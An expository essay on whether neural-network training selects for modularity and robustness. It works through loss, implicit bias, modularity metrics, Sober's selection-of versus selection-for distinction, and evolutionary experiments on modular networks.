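# Whether training selects for modularity and robustness in neural networks

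## What training does, and what modularity and robustness are

A neural network is modular to the extent that it divides into parts that work largely independently, and robust to the extent that it keeps working when its inputs, weights or parts change. Each term covers several properties, which need separate tests. Training usually rewards low error rather than any of these properties directly. Researchers disagree about whether modularity and robustness, where they appear, arise because they help lower the error or for some other reason.

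### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another list, such as a score for each possible label. It does so through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training changes only the weights and biases. The image classifiers in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) are small research networks, with four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each, but they start with about 400,000 weights. They learn from 50,000 or 60,000 images.

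Training usually begins with random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error on the training data, plus any penalties that the designers add. For numerical outputs a common measure of error is the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the examples. Take a network with a single weight w, which turns the input x into wx, and a single example with input 2 and target 6. The loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 it equals 16, and its slope there, the gradient, is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a small way against its slope:

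new w = w − η × (slope of the loss at w)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3, where the loss and its slope are both zero. In a large network, the same rule updates every weight at once.

Computing the slope over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Its steps point downhill only on average, because each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Adam, a widely used optimiser, refines SGD by also adapting the step size for each weight.

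### Many solutions with the same loss

Many weight settings give a large network the same low loss, and some of them compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Neither does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten.

For modularity, the freedom to mix inputs and separate them again later matters more. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) considers a task in which each of four outputs depends on only one of four inputs. A network can keep four separate paths, or it can mix the inputs in its early layers and undo the mixing later. In the simplest case, two hidden neurons carry a + b and a − b instead of a and b. Half the sum of their values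 is a, and half the difference is b, so the network can produce the same outputs with the same error. There are far more ways to mix the inputs than to keep them separate, so modular networks are a small fraction of those that solve the task.

Other parameter settings produce the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs. In one experiment in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, networks learned random labels for 3,000 images made of random pixels. Such a network has memorised its examples, so its low loss on them doesn't show how it would perform on any other image. A network with enough capacity can also memorise real photographs without learning anything that helps it label new ones.

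When several solutions have the same loss, the one that training reaches depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. An optimiser's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 has zero loss, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). Gradient descent from (0, 0), with small steps, ends at (1, 1), because the slope of the loss is the same for both weights at every step, so they rise together. From (1, 0) it ends at (1.5, 0.5). The loss does not favour (1, 1) over the other pairs. A penalty on the squares of the weights would favour it, but the penalty would be part of the loss, and training would then select for small weights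 in the strict sense that having them lowers the loss.

### Wiring, function and specialisation

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular when its neurons form groups that are strongly connected inside and weakly connected to each other. It is functionally modular when different groups matter for different tasks, whatever the wiring. A network can have either kind without the other. For example, it may consist of two densely wired halves with few links between them, while both halves work on both tasks. Or the neurons for one task may sit among the neurons for another and have strong links to them, yet disabling the first set leaves the other task unharmed.

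Specialisation is narrower than modularity and concerns one part and one function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "functional specialisation" when a function consistently recruits only one component of a system, and "modularity" when that specialisation is very pronounced. If a network has a few neurons that respond only to curved edges and thousands that take part in everything, it has some specialisation but very little modularity.

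Separate parts do not necessarily follow the logic of the task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, distinguish specialisation, meaning different modules for different functions, from reuse, meaning one module for the same function wherever it occurs. A network that has to add two pairs of numbers might learn addition twice, in two modules with separate weights, where an engineer would have built one module and used it for both pairs.

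### Measuring the wiring

The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, comes from research on social and other networks. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined it for a graph, that is, a set of points (nodes) with links between them. Somebody, or some algorithm, first divides the nodes into groups. Then

Q = Σ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

where eᵢ is the share of all links that run inside group i, aᵢ is the share of all link ends that belong to group i, and Σ stands for the sum over the groups. If link ends joined at random, a share of about aᵢ² of the links would fall inside group i, so Q is the share of links inside groups minus the share that chance would put there. The subtraction matters because a single group that contains every node would otherwise get a perfect score of 1. With the subtraction it gets 1 − 1 = 0.

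A small example has four input neurons, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and four output neurons, A3, A4, B3 and B4. Both A inputs connect to both A outputs, both B inputs connect to both B outputs, and one stray link runs from A2 to B3. That makes nine links. Four of them run inside group A and four inside group B, so eᵢ is 4/9 for each group. Each group has nine of the eighteen link ends, so aᵢ is 1/2. Then

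Q = 2 × (4/9 − 1/4) = 7/18, or about 0.39.

Without the stray link, Q would be 0.5, and if every input were connected to every output, it would be 0. Dividing the nine-link graph into inputs and outputs instead gives −0.5, because no link then runs inside a group. Q therefore depends on how the network is divided, and when researchers report a network's Q, they often mean the highest value found in a search over divisions.

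Newman and Girvan found that Q is typically about 0.3 to 0.7 in networks with strong community structure, but its maximum depends on the number of groups. Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that the maximum is 1 − 1/g for g groups of equal size, or 0.5 for two. For two dense, equal modules joined by a fraction p of the possible cross-links, they derive Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). With p = 1/8, as in the small example, this again gives 7/18. The highest Q that a search can find also tends to rise with the size of the network, and *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns that random graphs can reach high values by chance. A high Q is therefore evidence of modules only if comparable random graphs have a clearly lower Q.

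Studies of neural networks also use the normalised cut. Each group has a ratio, which is the total strength of the links that leave it divided by the total strength of all links at its neurons. Links inside the group count twice, once for each end. The cut is the sum of these ratios, and here a low value means a modular network. In the nine-link graph, each group has one departing link and nine link ends, so the cut is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. The fully connected version has a cut of 1. The spectral clustering algorithm searches for a division with a low cut.

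As a baseline, researchers shuffle the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and then measure the cut again. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes absolute clusterability, which is higher when the cut is lower, from relative clusterability, which compares the network's cut with those of 50 shuffled copies. A network can have a low cut just because most of its weights are zero, and only the comparison reveals this.

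Both Q and the cut require a graph, and there is more than one way to turn a neural network into one. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* uses neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as link strengths, which discards the signs of the weights and all the biases. Strong links therefore count as close coupling even when their effects always cancel or when they come from a neuron that is almost never active. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the link strengths, so it may also change how modular the network appears.

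Qian and colleagues build a different graph. They scale each neuron's incoming weights to a common length, then link neurons in the same layer according to how similar those weights are. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights across an image, so building a graph from one also requires a rule for condensing each grid into one number. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports similar results from two such rules. This suggests that the choice between them matters little, but the other choices in building the graph could still affect the results.

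### Measuring the function

Functional measures of modularity do not use the network's wiring. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applies one to language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. The paper represents each task by pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. For example, "the key" calls for "is", and "the keys" calls for "are". For every neuron, it estimates how far the model's preference between the two answers would shift if the neuron took the value it has on the other prompt. The top 0.1% of neurons by this estimate make up the set for that task.

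The overlap of two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with 200 in common have an overlap of 200/1,800, or 11%. In a functionally modular network, overlap is high between tasks of the same kind and low between tasks of different kinds. Han and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.1% and repeated the comparison with cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%.

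Because the overlap is based on an estimate, researchers also need a damage test, in which they disable the neurons that matter for task A and measure performance on both A and B. A drop on A alone proves little, because A may be the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) therefore requires a double dissociation, the standard test in neuroscience. Damage to one part must impair A but not B, and damage to another part must do the reverse.

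The parts can be combinations of neurons' activities or individual weights, as well as neurons. If one neuron carries a + b and another a − b, disabling either harms both the task that needs a and the task that needs b. Removing the sum of their activities, which carries only a, harms only the first task. Saha and colleagues search for such combinations, so they may find modules in a network that has none among its neurons. Csordás and colleagues test individual weights instead, because two functions can share a neuron that only passes signals along and still do their computing in different weights. A finding that a network lacks modules therefore applies only to the kind of part tested.

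### Five properties called robustness

Generalisation, the most familiar of the five, is good performance on new data from the same source as the training data. Researchers measure it on examples kept out of training. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, networks trained on one collection of photographs without special measures against memorisation labelled 65% of the training photographs correctly but only 41.5% of the new ones. Guessing among the ten labels would give 10%, so the networks generalised, but poorly.

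A network is resistant to distribution shift if it performs well when the data in use differ from its training data. Csordás and colleagues study this with written commands, testing networks on combinations that were missing from training. A network may handle "walk twice" and "jump" correctly but fail on "jump twice".

A network is adversarially robust if its output stays correct under small input changes chosen to cause an error. In a common attack, the attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change an image's pixels in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the changes too small for a person to notice. The network may then label a photograph of a cat as a dog. Random noise of the same size is much less likely to cause such an error, because it isn't chosen to raise the loss.

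The remaining two concern the network itself. A flat minimum is a solution whose loss rises little when the weights change slightly. If the loss is (w − 3)², shifting w from 3 to 3.1 raises it by only 0.01. If the loss is 100(w − 3)², the same shift raises it by 1, and the minimum is sharp. A network has damage tolerance if removing or disturbing its neurons, layers or other parts lowers its performance only a little. For example, a damage-tolerant classifier might keep nearly all its accuracy after an engineer switches off a tenth of its neurons.

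A network can have one of these properties without having another. For example, if a ReLU neuron has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, rescaling them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the network's output the same for every input, so its generalisation and adversarial robustness don't change. But the network becomes less robust to changes in the outgoing weight. Adding 0.1 to that weight now doubles the neuron's contribution, whereas before it would have increased it by a tenth.

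A network can tolerate damage without being adversarially robust. If three identical copies of a classifier decide by majority vote, the system still works when any one copy is lost, but a picture that fools one copy fools all three. A network can also score well on an ordinary test set without being adversarially robust, since the test set contains no pictures that an attacker has altered. A network with one module per task may lose a task completely when its module is lost, because modularity determines which tasks the damage affects, while damage tolerance determines how badly they are affected.

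## Selection of and selection for, applied to gradient descent

In biology, a trait may spread because it helps organisms, or it may spread without being of any use. The philosopher Elliott Sober called the first case "selection for" a trait and the second "selection of" a trait in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). A close parallel in neural networks is the question of whether a network has a property because the property lowers the loss.

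### Hearts, coloured balls and spandrels

On Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait, according to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008), if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, whether or not the trait is the cause. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make thumping noises. If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both traits spread, but only the pumping helps the animals, so there is selection of both traits and selection for pumping alone.

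Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, illustrates the difference with a child's toy. A closed cylinder contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones, along with a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, the green balls end up at the bottom. They get through because they are small, and a small red ball would get through just as well, so there is selection of green balls but selection for small size.

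The definition needs a standard of success. Sober counted a ball as successful if it reached the bottom, but if he had instead required it to stay at the top, there would be selection for large size. In nature the standard is survival and reproduction, and in training it is low loss. Training selects for a property if the property lowers the loss under the training conditions. Selection of a property can then mean that the property ends up in the trained network for any reason, which is slightly broader than Sober's usage.

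In biology, a useless trait can spread in several ways. The gene that causes it may also have a useful effect, or may sit so close to a useful gene on the chromosome that offspring inherit both. Similarly, each weight in a neural network affects many outputs, so a change that lowers the loss through one output also alters the others.

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, took their best-known example from architecture. When a dome rests on round arches, tapering triangular spaces called spandrels remain between the arches. The builders of St Mark's in Venice needed the arches to support the dome, and the spandrels came with them. Mosaics fill the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the builders had designed the arches around them. Gould and Lewontin were criticising biologists who divided an organism into separate traits and proposed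 an adaptive story for each. Thinking of a benefit for a module in a neural network is just as easy, but a plausible benefit doesn't show why the module is there. Even a real benefit may have come after the property, just as the spandrels became useful once artists had decorated them.

### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection could distinguish between traits that always occur together. He made the argument at greatest length with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). In Sober's reconstruction, the argument begins with what would have happened if the traits had occurred separately. If hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping, then silent hearts that pumped would have spread, and noisy hearts that didn't pump would not. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini held that such a claim could be true only if a mind chose between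 the traits or there were a law about which traits selection favours. Natural selection has no mind, and they thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps a creature depends so heavily on the creature's circumstances. They concluded that there is no selection for one of the traits without the other.

Sober replies that dependence on circumstances doesn't rule out laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of every other body, yet physicists still have a law of gravity. More importantly, he argues that "selection for" describes a cause, and scientists can separate causes that usually occur together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that a drinker who wonders whether the whisky or the ice is making him tipsy can find out by trying each without the other. Biologists can likewise muffle a heart without stopping it, or disable two linked genes separately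 and then together. Although the experimenters have minds, they are discovering facts about a mindless process.

The traits sometimes separate in nature, without an experiment. Fodor had asked whether polar bears benefit from being white or from matching their surroundings. In a letter to the London Review of Books, the philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed to ptarmigan and mountain hares, which change colour with the seasons. Whiteness helps only where it provides camouflage, which helps in every setting.

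Fodor extended the objection to learning. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, summarises Fodor's example of an animal rewarded for choosing a green triangle. Its choices don't reveal whether it responds to the colour, the shape or the combination. Harnad agrees, but answers that further experiments that separate the features would settle the matter, as in any other science.

For a neural network, such experiments answer only part of the question. Suppose that every triangle in the training images is green and nothing else is. A researcher who shows the trained network red triangles and green squares may find that it relies on colour. But a network that relied on shape would have had the same loss on the training images. Training therefore didn't select for using colour rather than shape, and the network's reliance on colour must be explained by the optimiser, the architecture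 or the starting weights. The heart is different because its two traits have different effects on survival even while they occur together.

### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Sober defined selection in terms of populations of organisms, but gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. In Arthur's account, it needs a system whose features vary randomly, some states that persist longer than others, and enough continuity for each state to persist about as well as the states just before it.

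Arthur's main illustration is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, which must spell out a particular phrase. Someone who spun all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find it. If each wheel stopped as soon as it showed the right letter, the search would take about ten minutes, even for someone who worked on one wheel at a time. The correct letters accumulate even though there is only one lock and nobody copies it.

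Arthur counts SGD as another instance. The weights are the features, and the random batches make them vary. Near an optimum the slopes are small, so the weights change slowly and the state persists. A small learning rate also makes each state similar to the last. He acknowledges that the variation isn't purely random, because the gradient gives it a direction, but he sees little harm in including such cases. He compares them to animal breeding, which satisfies the usual conditions for selection even though the breeder controls the variation.

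Some AI safety researchers use the behavioural selection model to predict the motivations of trained systems. The model applies a similar idea inside the network. In this model, a pattern of computation gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward in training.

Arthur's account fits SGD less well than it first appears to. Gradient descent on the whole dataset may reach the same solution as SGD without any random variation. A network's state also persists wherever the slope is small, even on a plateau where the loss is high. And Arthur excludes a sieve like Sober's toy because it sorts a fixed set of objects and generates no new ones. He is asking how complex adaptations can build up, while Sober's distinction concerns which property causes the sorting. Sober's distinction can therefore apply to a process that fails Arthur's test.

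Critics in online discussions of AI alignment argue that gradient descent is not selection, because it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no competition. Defenders of the term reply that the possible next steps are the candidates and that the steepest one is selected. But gradient descent calculates the direction of the step without trying the alternatives, whereas an evolutionary algorithm measures the performance of many variants and keeps the better ones.

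The philosopher Justin Garson holds that biological functions are the effects that a selection process favoured. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) includes the selection of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, during an animal's life. One objection is that this makes "selection" an empty word, since at some level of abstraction every newly formed synapse could count as selected. Garson answers by distinguishing neural selection, where some synapses last at the expense of others, from neural construction, where activity builds synapses without such a contest.

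In a later paper, Garson considers rocks on a beach, where the soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain. Nobody would say that the function of a rock's hardness is to resist erosion. He first tried to exclude such cases by requiring that members of a population affect each other's chances of lasting. Critics pointed out that rocks in a tumbler also affect each other's chances when they grind together. He now requires that the members affect each other by using common resources, as animals do at a waterhole.

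A network's weights come close to meeting this condition. They share the remaining error, so if one path through the network learns to predict the target early, little error is left to change the others. But training changes the weights' values without removing any weights, so they don't compete to survive. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries behaviours and training strengthens the rewarded ones, is a better fit. If a language model samples several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable, the others must become less probable, because the probabilities add up to one. Garson counts trial-and-error learning as selection, as when an infant learns which cry brings its father.

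Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in what they can explain. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) recounts Sober's argument that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has the traits it has rather than others. Selection explains why striped zebras became common, but a particular zebra has stripes because of its inheritance and development. Training changes the same network at every step, so the slope of the loss can help explain why that network has the weights it has. In this respect, gradient descent resembles development more than natural selection.

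The classification matters most to philosophers who use selection to explain meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which the content of a mental state depends on functions, which usually depend on a history of selection. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the internal states of models trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that later fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs. The argument concerns what training selected for, so it doesn't show that training involves no selection.

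Explaining modularity or robustness doesn't require deciding whether gradient descent counts as selection. Sober's distinction needs only a standard of success and a causal question about it, and training provides both. But the analogy doesn't guarantee that training will find every property that would lower the loss. Arthur gives the example of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. The change takes at least five steps if every intermediate string has to be a word, and other pairs of words may have no route between them. Gradient descent is similarly restricted because it follows the local slope and may never reach a better solution elsewhere.

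### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a property can appear with or without selection for it. The model turns an input x into abx, and its task is to return the input unchanged. For a single example with x = 1, the loss is

L = (ab − 1)²

Every pair of weights with ab = 1 has zero loss, such as (1, 1) and (4, 1/4). These pairs compute the same function but differ in flatness. At (1, 1), adding 0.1 to either weight raises the loss to 0.01. At (4, 1/4), adding 0.1 to a raises it to only about 0.0006, but adding 0.1 to b raises it to 0.16. The curvature of the loss in the steepest direction is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, 1/4).

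Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. In this model it changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a

Multiplying the first rate by 2a gives the rate at which a² changes, and multiplying the second by 2b gives the rate for b². Both products are −4ab(ab − 1), so a² − b² never changes. From a = b = 0.5, where this difference is zero, gradient flow ends at (1, 1). From a = 3.99 and b = 0, it ends very close to (4, 1/4). The starting weights, not the loss, therefore determine how flat the solution is. At a = b = 0, both slopes are zero, so the weights don't move, although the loss is 1. Arthur's account does not rule out a bad state persisting in this way.

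Now suppose that at every step random noise disturbs the two weights independently, with mean zero and variance σ². Write ε for the noise in a and δ for the noise in b. When ab = 1, the error is

(a + ε)(b + δ) − 1 = aδ + bε + εδ

Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross terms, which leaves an expected loss of

σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, the expected loss is about 0.161 at (4, 1/4) and about 0.020 at (1, 1). The two solutions still compute the same function when undisturbed, but the flatter one has an eighth of the loss, so training under these conditions selects for flatness.

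For other values of ab, the expected loss also includes (ab − 1)². Gradient flow on this total no longer preserves a² − b², which shrinks at the rate 4σ². At σ = 0.1 it halves every 17 units of training time, or about every 1,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Training approaches a solution with equal weights and ab = 0.99 from any starting point not on the line a = −b. This solution has a small error in its undisturbed output but is flatter than the solutions with ab = 1.

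This model gives a small example of Fodor's problem. Apart from a constant, the noise adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, just as a weight penalty would. Among the model's perfect solutions, those with smaller weights are also flatter, so its results alone can't show whether the noise selects for small weights or for flatness.

In the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, flatness doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 is a perfect solution, and noise adds 2σ² to the expected loss whatever the weights are. All the solutions are therefore equally flat, so noise doesn't favor small weights, although a penalty does. In the product model, then, noise selects for flatness and produces small weights as a side effect, while flatness is a side effect of a penalty's selection for small weights.

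### Five origins of a property

An explicit target is a property that designers reward on purpose, through a term in the loss or a training procedure made for it. If they add noise to the weights to get flat solutions, flatness is an explicit target. If they instead train the same model on a chip whose stored weights fluctuate, the expected loss is the same, but the selection for flatness is unintended. Flatness has the same cause in both cases, even though the designers' purpose differs. Harnad makes a similar point about animal breeding, which he treats as natural selection in an environment that happens to contain a breeder.

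A byproduct is present because it accompanies another property that was selected for. When engineers add a penalty to keep the product model's weights small, flatness is a byproduct, like the spaces between the arches.

Implicit bias comes from the optimiser. Near a perfect solution of the product model, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small error in the steepest direction by 1 − 2η(a² + b²). With a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.6 at (1, 1), so the error shrinks towards zero. At (4, 1/4) it is about −2.2, so the error changes sign and more than doubles with every step. Gradient descent cannot settle at this sharper solution because the step size is too large, even though the loss is zero at both points. Experiments are needed to establish whether this happens in real networks and whether it helps them.

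Some structure is present before training. The product model ends with equal weights under gradient flow if it starts with equal weights. In larger networks, the architecture provides much more of this initial structure. For instance, a convolutional network connects each neuron to a small patch of the image, so its wiring is local before training.

A single property can have several of these origins. For example, an architecture might give a network rough modules, which a penalty on long connections might then make more distinct. A researcher who found only one of these two causes would have an incomplete explanation.

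### Four tests

Researchers can test whether the loss depends on the property, whether changing only the property changes the loss, whether the property disappears when they remove the pressure for it, and whether it was present at initialisation. The typical results depend on how the property arose.

| Origin | Does the loss depend on it? | Does changing it alone change the loss? | Does it disappear without the pressure? | Was it there at initialisation? |
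|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit target | Yes, by design | Yes | Usually | Usually not |
| Unintended selection for | Yes, through the data or the training conditions | Yes | Usually | Usually not |
| Byproduct | Only through another property | No | Only if the pressure on the other property goes | Usually not |
| Implicit bias | No | No | No, but it may with another optimiser | Usually not |
| Structure present before training | No | No | No | Yes |

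The tests cannot distinguish a property that the designers explicitly targeted from one that was selected for unintentionally, because that requires knowing what the designers intended. Each test can also give misleading results.

The formula for the loss isn't enough to apply the first test. In the product model, the formula is (ab − 1)² with or without noise, and neither a nor b appears in it separately. Flatness affects the loss only through the conditions, such as noise, under which training evaluates the formula. Data can also make a property affect the loss without changing the formula. If some of the training images are blurred, networks that tolerate blur have a lower loss, although the formula has no term for blur.

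Changing one property of a network usually changes others. If a researcher cuts the connections between two modules and the loss rises, the cause may be the lost connections rather than the new degree of modularity. Changes that preserve the network's outputs avoid this problem. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the flatness of a solution without changing its function, and mixing and unmixing signals, as in the task that Qian and colleagues studied, changes modularity without changing the function. If the loss stays the same after such a change, the property does not itself lower the loss at that point. But the property may have helped earlier in training, so the test is more informative when researchers repeat it on checkpoints saved during training.

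Two properties can also substitute for each other, like two genes that do the same job, so removing only one has no effect. This is one reason biologists disable both genes at once in the third gene experiment Sober describes.

The result of the removal test depends on when the pressure stops. Suppose that noise has moved the product model from (4, 1/4) to nearly equal weights, and an engineer then switches the noise off. The model stays close to (1, 1), because nothing in the remaining loss pushes it back. Retraining from the original weights without noise reveals the noise's effect on flatness, since the model then stays at (4, 1/4). Without that comparison, an observer could wrongly conclude that the noise had no effect. Biological traits can also outlast the selection that produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the emu, whose wings no longer serve for flight,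 although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying.

Training may preserve a property that was present at initialisation because it helps reduce the loss. In biology, selection can maintain a trait by removing harmful mutations long after the trait has become universal. Similarly, training might erase the local structure of a network's starting weights if that structure didn't help reduce the loss. Researchers therefore need to compare the trained network both with its own initial state and with a network trained on a task where the structure is of no use.

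### Selection by engineers

Gradient descent is only part of the process that produces a network. Engineers also choose its architecture, learning rate, penalties and length of training. They usually train several versions, test them on data that wasn't used to set the weights, and keep the best ones. They base the next round of designs on those.

This outer loop is selection in a much more ordinary sense than gradient descent is. It meets the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection, which Arthur takes as his starting point. The designs vary, some are more likely than others to have successors, and the successors resemble them. The designs also compete for computing time and the engineers' attention, which are common resources of the kind Garson requires.

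The standard of success is different too. Within a training run, the loss is computed on the training data, so a network that has memorised its examples can have as low a loss as one that has learned a general rule. Engineers who compare scores on held-out data will discard the first and keep the second, so they select for generalisation even where gradient descent does not. Stopping a run when the held-out score begins to fall has a similar effect, because engineers are then choosing among successive states of one network.

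Engineers' choices also affect the structure a network has before training begins. If engineers adopted an architecture because earlier versions of it generalised well, its built-in structure is a result of selection, but not by the loss in the current run. The explanation of a property can therefore depend on whether we consider a single training run or the history of the design.

Engineers may also select for something other than what they intend. Fodor thought that a breeder's intentions determine which trait the breeder selects for, but on Sober's definition this depends on what caused a design to succeed, which is its score on a particular held-out set. Suppose that twenty designs would each label 80% of all new images correctly, and that engineers test them on 1,000 images. If the designs made their errors independently, luck alone would give the best of them a score of about 82%. Its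 advantage would disappear on a fresh set of images, so retesting on fresh images distinguishes generalisation from a good fit to one test.

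## Evidence from simulated evolution

An evolutionary algorithm scores every network in a population and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of those that scored best. This is selection in the biological sense, except that a researcher sets the criterion for success. The researcher can therefore add a single selection pressure, run the evolution again and see whether modules or robustness appear.

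### Goals that change

Several of these experiments use the same small task. The network receives a grid of pixels four wide and two high, called the retina. Some patterns in the left half count as a left object, and a slightly different set in the right half counts as a right object. The network has to output whether both objects are present ("L and R") or, in another version, whether at least one is ("L or R"). Each of the eight pixels is on or off, so there are only 256 possible images, and researchers can test a network on all of them. An engineer would probably build one part for each half of the retina and a small third part to combine their outputs.

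Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, claimed that evolution produces modular networks if the goal keeps changing. Their networks had to recognize objects in the left (L) and right (R) halves of a simulated retina. Networks that evolved for "L and R" alone were not modular. When the goal switched between "L and R" and "L or R" every few generations, the networks developed a module for each half of the retina and a final part that combined the answers, so only the final part had to change at each switch.

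The proposed explanation is that a modular network needs fewer parameter changes when the goal switches. Suppose that one neuron has the value +1 if there is a left object and −1 if there isn't, and that another does the same for the right. The output neuron adds the two values and its bias, and a total of zero or more means yes. With a bias of −1, the answer is yes only if both objects are present, so the network computes "L and R". With a bias of 0, one object is enough, so it computes "L or R". A single mutation to the bias can switch the network from one to the other. In a non-modular network, the same switch might require changes to most of the parameters, and random mutation seldom makes many correct changes together. Modular networks should therefore recover sooner after each switch and leave more copies.

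In 2022, a group of AI safety researchers tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment and got non-modular networks with both the fixed and the alternating goal. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the rule for choosing parents didn't make the networks modular. The replication wasn't exact, because they used simpler rules for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon did and left out a second experiment, on logic circuits. But they argued, reasonably, that an effect general enough to explain modularity in living things shouldn't depend on such details.

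They suspected that repeating one switch caused the problem. A modular network adapts fairly well to many changes of goal, but for any particular change there may be a tangled network that needs even fewer adjustments. Alternating between the same two goals favors the tangled network. They proposed drawing goals from a large set that share the same subtasks and never repeating a goal, so that tuning to a particular switch would not help. They also acknowledged that their algorithm might be unable to find the modular solutions.

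Even if changing goals produce modules, it isn't clear how much of the modularity in nature they explain. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough. Selection for the ability to adapt quickly may also be weak, because that ability helps only in the long run. They therefore tested a cause that could operate while the goal stayed the same.

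### The cost of connections

An animal has to build and maintain the connections in its brain, and signals take time and energy to travel along them. Clune and colleagues tested whether these demands alone could produce modules. They evolved networks for the fixed goal "L and R" under two conditions. In the first, success depended only on performance, meaning the share of the 256 images that a network judged correctly. In the second, success also depended on a connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections, with the neurons placed to minimize this sum. The algorithm took the connection cost into account only a quarter of the time, so that performance mattered more. Each condition had 50 runs, in which 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations.

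The researchers also measured how quickly networks adapted to a new goal. They kept running trials until each condition had produced 50 perfect networks, then changed the goal and counted the generations until performance was perfect again.

| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
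| Runs with a pair of neurons that solved the two halves perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "L and R" to "L or R" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "L or R" to "L and R" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues suggest that penalizing connections improved performance because networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to get right, and because a mutation in a modular network disturbs only one part. Without the penalty, many populations stayed among non-modular networks with many connections that performed well but not perfectly. On the "L and R" task, obtaining 50 perfect networks took 320 runs without the penalty and 110 with it.

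The adaptation results are less clear evidence that modularity helps. The networks evolved under pressure to reduce connections were sparser as well as more modular, and that pressure continued after the goal changed. Either the sparsity or the continued pressure could explain part of their faster adaptation. A cleaner comparison would evolve modular and non-modular networks with the same number of connections under the same pressure.

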